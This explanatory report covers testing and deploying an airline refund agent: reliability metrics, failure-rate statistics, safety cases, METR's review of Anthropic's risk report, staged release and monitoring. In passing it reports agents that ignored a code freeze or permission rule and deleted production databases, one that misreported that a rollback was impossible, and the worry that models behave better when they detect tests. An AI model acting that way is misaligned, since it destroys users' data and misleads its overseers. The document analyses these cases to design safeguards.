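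Repeating a task under ideal conditions may still overstate an agent's reliability. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) extends pass^k to a surface *R*(*k*, *ε*, *λ*), where *ε* is how much testers alter the task and *λ* is how badly the tools fail. Rabanser and colleagues change one condition at a time, so they cannot detect when an agent can handle a reworded request or a failed tool call separately but not both together.

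### What 24 months of models showed

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning, and the 26 corrected airline tasks from τ-bench. Their protocol called for five runs of each task under the same conditions and five rewordings of each instruction. In further runs, they altered data formats or injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls.

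Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability, the average of the first three dimensions, improved much less. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. Outcome consistency remained low. Agents chose similar actions from run to run but varied their order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

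The table compares two of the models with GPT-5.2, using figures from Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page.

| Model | Accuracy on τ-bench | Outcome consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

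Whether reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale used to compare them. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, overall reliability rose only from 0.81 to 0.89, but its gap from a perfect score shrank by about 40%, nearly as much as the error rate, which fell by 48%. Most of the gain came from predictability, however, which depends partly on accuracy. An agent that was certain of every answer would have a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so its score would have risen by 0.19 even if it had become no better at recognizing its own mistakes.

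The airline would gain more from knowing whether staff can use the agent's confidence to choose which refunds to check. For most models on τ-bench, confidence was little help, because accuracy hardly improved when the researchers kept only the most confident answers. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did modestly better.

The samples are also small. The percentages in the table are consistent with 78 runs per model, or three per task, although the paper describes five per task. If there were 78 runs, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in five and GPT-5.2 in four, so the slight drop in safety could easily be chance. Five violations in 78 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 14%, which is far above the refund agent's 0.01% limit for acting outside its authority.

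Robustness scores may be high partly because the tests are mild. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. With faults injected into 20% of calls, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would return an error to the agent. GPT-4o's rewordings of the questions also vary in difficulty. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names France and Paris, which saves the agent two steps.

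Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge further limits. They used one scaffold for each set of tasks, and other scaffolds could give different results. Setting the randomness to zero may have made agents look more consistent than they would be in real use. They also chose to weight consistency, predictability and robustness equally, but an airline might care far more about one than another. By late November 2026, the tracker had added no models newer than those in the paper, so its scores don't cover the current leading models.

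### Whether enough capability would make this redundant

Agents with similar accuracy can differ meaningfully in reliability. On the tracker, one agent with 50.3% accuracy scores 0.80 for overall reliability, while another with 52.8% scores 0.73. Separate measures of reliability would be unnecessary if agents were always right, but Rabanser and colleagues argue that models are unlikely to reach perfect accuracy soon because researchers will keep designing harder benchmarks.

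The reply is stronger for benchmarks than for the airline, whose task doesn't get harder each year. The overlap also begins earlier than the reply implies. If an agent's average accuracy is *a*, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)². That floor is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%, so consistency scores have little room to differ well before accuracy reaches 100%.

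Even so, 99% accuracy would mean 400 mishandled requests a month, ten times the airline's limit for wrong payments alone. An average also can't show whether the remaining failures are missing explanations or leaked addresses. For a highly capable agent, the airline needs less information about consistency and more about the rate of each kind of failure, which takes many runs to measure.

### How many clean runs a target needs

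If runs fail independently with probability *q*, the chance of *n* clean runs is, as before, (1 − *q*)^*n*. To rule out a rate of *q* or more with 95% confidence, testers need enough clean runs to make that chance at most 5%:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *q*) ≈ 3 / *q*

If a system completes *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes it as very accurate for large *n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no complications after a new operation. After 100 operations without a complication, a surgeon still can't rule out a complication rate of nearly 3%.

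The table applies the rule to the refund agent's illustrative limits.

| Failure | Limit | Clean runs needed | Equivalent time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as a letter without a reason | 1 in 50 | 150 | 3 hours |
| Moderate, such as a wrong payment | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 days |
| Serious, such as acting without authority | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| Critical, disclosing personal data | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 7.5 months |

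The airline can test all four limits with one set of runs. It could run 300,000 cases, check every letter for disclosures, and check the payments in a random 3,000.

Requiring zero failures also rejects many good agents. An agent that made wrong payments at half the permitted rate would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without one. The airline can allow some failures if it does more runs. About 10,500 runs with at most five wrong payments support the same claim as 3,000 with none, and the same agent would pass 57% of the time. The airline must choose the number of runs and the number of failures allowed in advance. If it kept testing until the results looked good enough, the 95% confidence level would no longer hold.

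Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, which concentrates runs on the conditions most likely to expose a failure. Suppose disclosures can occur only when someone asks about another person's booking, and 1 request in 100 is of this kind. An overall limit of 1 in 100,000 then becomes 1 in 1,000 among those requests, and 3,000 clean runs are enough. This reduction assumes that the other 99% of requests are safe, and checking that by testing alone would again take about 300,000 runs. A better approach would be to have the bookings system block the agent from seeing any record except the verified customer's, and to inspect that rule directly.

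### Rates that testing alone cannot establish

For the strictest targets in aviation, no feasible number of tests is enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Even if engineers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average for one failure, which would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

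Finding and fixing bugs doesn't avoid the problem. Some models predict a program's reliability after the next fix from how its failure rate has fallen during earlier repairs. Butler and Finelli applied one such model to six programs from an earlier experiment. Reaching the target would require removing between 9 and 58 bugs from each program, and finding the last one alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

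Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in service but can process them quickly in a test. The refund agent partly fits this exception, since it gets about one request a minute and the airline can run many copies. If a run takes three minutes, 100 copies could finish 300,000 runs in about six days. The same copies would take 171 years to support a claim of one failure in a billion runs.

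Butler and Finelli also warned that checking an answer may take longer than producing it. If staff spent one minute checking each of 300,000 letters, they would need 5,000 hours.

### Why a clean record can mislead

The rule of three assumes independent runs. Suppose the airline reaches 3,000 runs by repeating 100 cases 30 times each. If the results of repeated runs of the same case have a correlation of 0.5, the 30 runs of each case count as 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.5), or about 1.9 independent runs. The whole test is then equivalent to about 194 independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Testing new cases therefore provides much more information than repeating the same ones.

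Failures in service cluster too, because many requests run on the same software version or hit the same outage. In the data on self-driving cars, Pan and colleagues found that one company's monthly disengagements varied about twice as much as independent events would, and another's about three times as much. Once they allowed for this extra variation, they could no longer distinguish the slight apparent decline in Waymo's disengagement rate from no change.

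The test cases also have to resemble real requests. Suppose the agent makes wrong payments on 0.05% of simple tickets and 1% of multi-leg ones. If multi-leg tickets make up 5% of the test but 20% of real requests, the overall rate is 0.0975% in the test, just inside the limit, but 0.24% in real use, or 96 wrong payments a month. The airline can avoid this mismatch by drawing test cases at random from past requests, or by testing each ticket type separately and weighting the results by how common each type is in real requests.

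A faulty answer key can make a correct action count as a failure. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench lists the flaws in the tasks that the team left out. Some keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbade it to cancel. When Rabanser and colleagues excluded the faulty tasks, every agent's accuracy rose and nearly every agent scored better for predictability and safety, since a wrong key makes a rightly confident agent look overconfident.

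When failures are rare, even a few errors in the answer key can badly distort the measured failure rate. If 1% of the airline's reference answers are wrong, a perfect agent will appear to make 30 wrong payments in 3,000 runs. Staff should examine every apparent failure and a sample of the successes, because a wrong reference answer can also hide a real mistake.

AI judges cause a similar problem. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to decide whether agents had broken rules and how severe each violation was. They list the judge's reliability as a limitation but don't report its error rate. If the airline's judge wrongly flags 1% of clean letters, it will raise about 3,000 false alarms in 300,000 runs, which could hide three real disclosures. Missed disclosures are worse than false alarms, because staff can read 3,000 flagged letters but nobody reads the letters the judge passes.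 If the judge misses 10% of disclosures planted to test it, the airline needs about 333,000 runs with no confirmed disclosure, instead of 300,000, to support the same claim.

Agents may also have access to the answers. Princeton's tracker describes three leaks the team closed in its GAIA set-up. A folder the agent could open contained the correct answers, file paths included the benchmark's name, and in many cases the agent went straight to a website that hosted a copy of the test. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* page records that the team withdrew results in December 2025 because test examples had ended up in the agent's demonstration file. Set-up faults can also lower scores. The GAIA agent failed every task involving an Excel file because a software component was missing.

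Another problem is that the agent could see from the file paths that it was taking a well-known test. This does not show that any model behaved differently as a result. But if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, clean runs are evidence only of how it behaves when it detects a test, however many there are. The airline should remove obvious clues, such as invented names and round-number fares, and compare the agent's failure rate in tests with the rate that staff find when they audit real cases of the same kind.

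### What the metrics leave unmeasured

The twelve metrics don't cover most of what the airline requires of its agent's goal. Success on τ-bench means only that the final database matches the answer key. The compliance metric detects when an agent breaks a listed rule to reach its target, but it misses harmful shortcuts that nobody thought to forbid.

The metric for action order measures whether an agent takes its steps in the same order each time, not whether its plan is sound. A refund agent that always cancelled the booking before checking for flown legs would still score 1.

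The metrics barely cover adaptation. The fault tests measure whether an agent can recover from a failed tool call within a run. The other metrics compare runs by an unchanging agent, so they can't measure how it will behave after it has stored a thousand cases or received further training. The airline would have to repeat the measurements periodically as the agent learned.

The metrics also leave out interaction between agents. In τ-bench, a single agent deals with a simulated customer, and no other agent changes the bookings. Rabanser and colleagues list multi-agent systems as a topic for later research. The airline has to count each run of the whole group as one trial if it wants to bound how often the refund, rebooking and sales agents jointly harm a passenger. A limit of 1 in 1,000 then requires 3,000 runs of all three agents together without such harm, and 1,000 separate runs of each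 agent would not count.

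## Deciding on release and watching the agent in use

The airline now has failure rates, inspected rules and a list of things its tests can't measure. Someone still has to explain why all this justifies letting the refund agent pay real customers. In industries such as rail and nuclear power, engineers write this explanation as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting.

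### A safety case for the refund agent

A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. For each, the writer states the assumptions behind it and the findings that would overturn it. Suppose the airline runs 30,000 test cases drawn from past requests and checks the payments in 12,000 of them. It decides beforehand to report simple and multi-leg tickets separately. The results are illustrative.

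| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosures stay under 1 in 100,000 | The bookings system shows the agent only the verified customer's records. No disclosures in 30,000 runs. | The identity check works, and the agent has no other source of personal data. | Another customer's data appears anywhere in a run. |
| Acts outside authority stay under 1 in 10,000 | The payment system rejects large refunds, repeat refunds and new bank details. No breaches in 30,000 runs. | The agent can't change these rules or use someone else's login. | The agent obtains a login or tool that nobody gave it. |
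| Wrong payments stay under 1 in 1,000 | 2 errors in 9,600 simple tickets and 17 in 2,400 multi-leg ones. | The answer key is right, and real requests resemble the test cases. | Audits find more errors in service than in the tests. |
| The agent pays what the airline owes, even under pressure | It took none of the planted shortcuts and ignored orders from unauthorised senders. | It behaves the same way when it can't tell that it is in a test. | Tickets marked as closed stop matching the payment records. |

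The first claim depends mostly on design. By the rule of three, 30,000 clean runs can only rule out a disclosure rate above 1 in 10,000, so the rest of the evidence has to come from inspecting the access rule. If an engineer discovered that the agent could also read old letters to other customers, the claim would fail even though no test result had changed.

The third claim fails for multi-leg tickets, where the agent made about one wrong payment in 140. It holds for simple tickets, where two errors in 9,600 put the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 1 in 1,500. Ordinary software can tell them apart by counting the flights in a booking. The airline should therefore restrict the agent to simple tickets and have the scaffold send the others to staff before the agent reads them. If multi-leg tickets make up a fifth of requests, staff will handle 8,000 cases a month, which would take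 about 670 hours at five minutes each.

If the same errors were scattered unpredictably across all tickets, no such restriction would help, and the airline should not let the agent pay without approval. A disclosure in the tests would be grounds to refuse release altogether until engineers had found and closed the route that allowed it. The airline should also ask someone who gains nothing from the release to challenge the argument for it, since the people who built the agent will naturally look for evidence in its favour.

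### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contains a much larger argument of this kind. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings makes eight claims. Some are about what the models can do or how likely they are to have harmful aims, and others are about whether safeguards would prevent the resulting harm. Anthropic also lists what could undermine the argument, including models recognising tests more often than the company believes.

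One claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour in general and is unknown to Anthropic. This rests on four narrower claims, each of which puts the chance only at "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak lines of evidence can support a strong conclusion, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If models behave better when they recognise a test, both the record of earlier models and the tests of current ones could be misleading. METR (2026) had already raised this concern in March about alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

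METR's best guess in October was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

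An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited no longer holds once a more capable model arrives, but a proven safeguard may still work on the next model. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had already raised its rating for this threat from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR's reviews of a different threat, AI that automates research, followed a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low but found that the evidence was not enough to show it. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models had been low, but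 thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can't fully check these judgements. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify.

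The airline's task is easier because wrong payments happen often enough to count, and the airline can afford them. But it rents its model, and the model's maker may keep the relevant evidence private, so the airline's safety case should depend as much as possible on limits that its own engineers can inspect.

### Release in stages

A safety case based on tests is a prediction, which the airline can check by giving the agent authority gradually. Nowaczyk suggests that agents start with mock tools, simulators or read-only access. The refund agent could then go through four stages, with numbers that are again illustrative.

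| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Decides each real request, but staff do the work without seeing its answer | It would have made wrong payments on fewer than 1 request in 100 |
| Act with approval | Prepares refunds and letters, which staff check and release | Its proposals are wrong on fewer than 1 request in 1,000 before staff correct them |
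| Act within limits | Settles simple claims up to 100 euros, while staff approve the rest | Audits match the test results, alarms detect planted faults, and staff have practised taking over |
| Act alone | Settles all simple claims up to 500 euros | None, but it keeps this authority only while audits stay within the limits |

The first threshold is looser because staff who catch 90% of errors can cut the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Even in the last stage, the agent hands over the cases that its requirement reserves for staff.

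Each stage can reveal something the previous one could not. An agent that only observes never writes to customers, so the airline doesn't learn how it handles an angry reply. The airline learns this in the second stage but might mistake approval for accuracy. Staff might approve 99.9% of proposals because the agent is very good or because they have stopped checking.

Time matters as well as the number of cases. The airline receives 3,000 requests in little more than two days, but two quiet days in May don't show how the agent would perform in the week after a storm. Each of the middle stages should therefore include a real disruption or a realistic rehearsal of one. The airline should also be able to move the agent back to an earlier stage. If the provider replaces the model, the new version should start again by observing, unless the airline's procedure for changes allows it to skip some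 stages.

### The limits of human approval

Approval becomes harder to do well as an agent improves. If an employee reviews 200 refunds a day and the agent gets one in 1,000 wrong, the employee will see about one wrong refund in a five-day week. An employee who approved every refund without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time, and their approval log would look almost the same as a careful colleague's.

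The airline can plant errors to measure how well its staff check payments. If it adds 100 wrong payments to the queue over a month and staff catch 60, they catch about 60% of errors. To keep wrong payments below 1 in 1,000, the agent's own error rate must then be below 1 in 400, not the 1 in 100 the airline might have assumed. Planting errors also gives staff more to find, which may help them stay alert. The payment system has to recognise the planted cases so it never pays them.

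Staff could decide a random sample of claims before they see the agent's answer. This prevents the answer from influencing them and gives the airline a second estimate of the agent's accuracy. For the other claims, the screen should show the fare rule and booking record next to the refund amount so that staff can check the amount against them.

People also try to avoid being asked for confirmation. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, users told agents to stop requesting it. Paying attention is not always enough either, because OpenAI's staff saw agents exchanging messages before the attack on Hugging Face but did not understand the messages.

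The airline should therefore require human approval for a few decisions where the person approving can see what is at stake. Software must also make the agent wait for that approval, since the agent may ignore an instruction to ask first.

### Three accidents in ordinary use

The best-known example is from July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a database. Fortune (2025) reports that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the agent and had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent changes to the live system. The agent changed it anyway, deleting records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data by hand. The news site The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

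The missing requirement was that an agent doing development work can't write to the production database, the one real users depend on. The freeze was an instruction that the software didn't enforce. After the accident, Replit began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. Separation would probably have prevented the loss. If Lemkin had already known a rollback procedure, the loss would have been a brief interruption, however the agent described it.

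In April 2026, an agent made by Cursor and running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent came across a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which took nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*). The outage lasted 30 hours, and PocketOS's customers temporarily lost access to their bookings. The founder, Jer Crane, at first reported that three months of reservations were gone, but the company recovered its data two days later.

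The agent had a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission, but PocketOS needed to enforce that rule with controls the agent couldn't ignore. Least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires, would have prevented the agent from deleting the volume. A confirmation step outside the agent would have given a person time to refuse. A recent backup stored elsewhere, which staff had practised restoring, could have shortened the outage.

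In *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, Baba Aissa (2026) reports that Crane blamed Cursor and Claude Opus, among others, while many people online blamed Crane. An operator can decide which logins an agent receives, even though it can't settle in advance who will be at fault.

A third case, from July 2026, resembles the first. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test one and destroyed it. The agent had unrestricted rights, and backups restored only part of the data. The missing requirement was that the agent's access should depend on which database it is connected to, not on whether it identifies the database correctly. With separate logins for the two databases, the mistake would have done no harm, and complete backups would have let the developer restore all the data.

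These accounts rely heavily on what the affected users reported. The agents' own explanations add little, although all three include an admission of fault. The PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken, but the Replit agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered. Investigators therefore need logs of what each agent did.

Three cases also can't show how common such accidents are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker, but the count doesn't give a failure rate, and Cyera sells products for controlling agents.

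### What to watch

No one could have read an alert and stopped the PocketOS agent within nine seconds. Anthropic's report distinguishes monitoring that reviews activity afterwards from measures that block an action. The airline needs to block irreversible actions, such as disclosures. It can use later monitoring to limit harm it can correct, such as an underpayment, and to notice when the agent is getting worse.

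Violations, including those that a rule blocked, are the most direct sign of trouble. If the payment system usually rejects two refunds a week and then rejects 50, the agent is attempting something new, even though no customer has lost money. Cost and retries often change before results do. When a changed form causes problems for the agent, a typical refund may take 20 tool calls instead of 8 and still end correctly.

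Either a rise or a fall in the share of requests on which the agent asks for help can be a bad sign. A rise from 8% to 20% may mean that customers are asking about something the policy doesn't cover. A fall to 2% with no change in policy may mean that the agent has begun to guess. Departures from a standard plan are easiest to count if the plan has a fixed list of steps. The airline might ignore an extra lookup but investigate every payment made before an identity check.

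Some patterns don't show up in any single agent's log. Suppose the refund agent releases a seat, the rebooking agent reserves it, and the cycle repeats six times. Each agent's log contains only valid changes. The airline has to group log entries by booking, as well as by agent, to see the conflict. It should also monitor total traffic and the places where agents leave text for one another.

Monitors can fail without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a gap in a classifier, part of Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, went undetected for eleven months. The airline should therefore plant violations in its live monitoring every week and check that each one raises an alarm.

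### Setting an alarm

Suppose staff audit 200 randomly chosen refund decisions a day, or 1,400 a week. If the agent makes wrong payments at exactly its limit of 1 in 1,000, they will find 1.4 errors a week on average. The number will vary by chance, so an alarm set at two errors would go off often. The table gives the results for three higher thresholds, assuming errors are independent.

| Errors in a week that raise the alarm | False alarms a year | Chance of an alarm in a week if the error rate doubles | Chance if it rises fivefold | Yearly cost of false alarms |
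|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.7 | 53% | 97% | 23,100 euros |
| 4 | 2.8 | 31% | 92% | 7,400 euros |
| 5 | 0.7 | 15% | 83% | 2,000 euros |

If each alarm stops the agent for one day, staff have to settle about 1,070 simple claims per alarm. At five minutes per claim, this takes 89 hours and costs about 2,700 euros at an hourly wage of 30 euros.

A threshold of four is a reasonable choice. It misses a fivefold rise in only 8% of weeks and costs less than a third as much as a threshold of three. It is slow to detect a doubling, taking a little over three weeks on average, so the airline could add a second alarm that counts errors over three months and triggers a milder response, such as returning the agent to the approval stage. If errors cluster, as they often do in service, false alarms will be more common than the table shows.

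One confirmed failure of the most severe kind, such as a disclosure, should stop the agent until staff understand how it happened, even if the failure rate is still within the limit.

### What checking costs

Auditing 200 decisions a day at two minutes each takes 200 hours a month and costs 6,000 euros. Having staff approve all 32,000 simple claims would cost 32,000 euros, and at that price the airline might do better without an agent. Redundancy also uses computing power and delays customers, and it improves reliability less than it seems to when the checkers make the same mistakes.

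One proposal is to scale checks with risk. For a single check, let *p* be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, *c* the share of errors the check catches, *L* the loss from an error and *k* the cost of the check. The check pays for itself when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

Suppose the agent is wrong in one case in 1,000. Having an employee approve each case costs 1 euro and catches 90% of errors, so it is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about 1,100 euros. No refund within the agent's limit is that large. A second model that recalculates the amount might catch 60% of errors for 0.02 euros per case, which is worthwhile if an error costs more than about 33 euros. But if the model also rejects 5% of correct refunds and an employee has to review each one, the cost per case rises to 0.07 euros and the break-even point to about 117 euros. The airline could reasonably pay small refunds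 after a software check alone and add the second model for larger ones.

This calculation works for financial losses, but it is a poor way to decide on protection against disclosures, because the airline can't reliably price the harm from a leaked address that helps a stalker find someone. For disclosures, the airline should base the decision on the limit in the requirement, whatever the check costs.

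Checks also have to be scaled to the risk of each action rather than the risk of the overall task. The PocketOS agent was doing routine work when it deleted the volume, so a system that scaled its checks by task would have applied very few to that run. An airline that scales checks by action can let an agent read a thousand bookings without interruption but require it to stop before deleting one.
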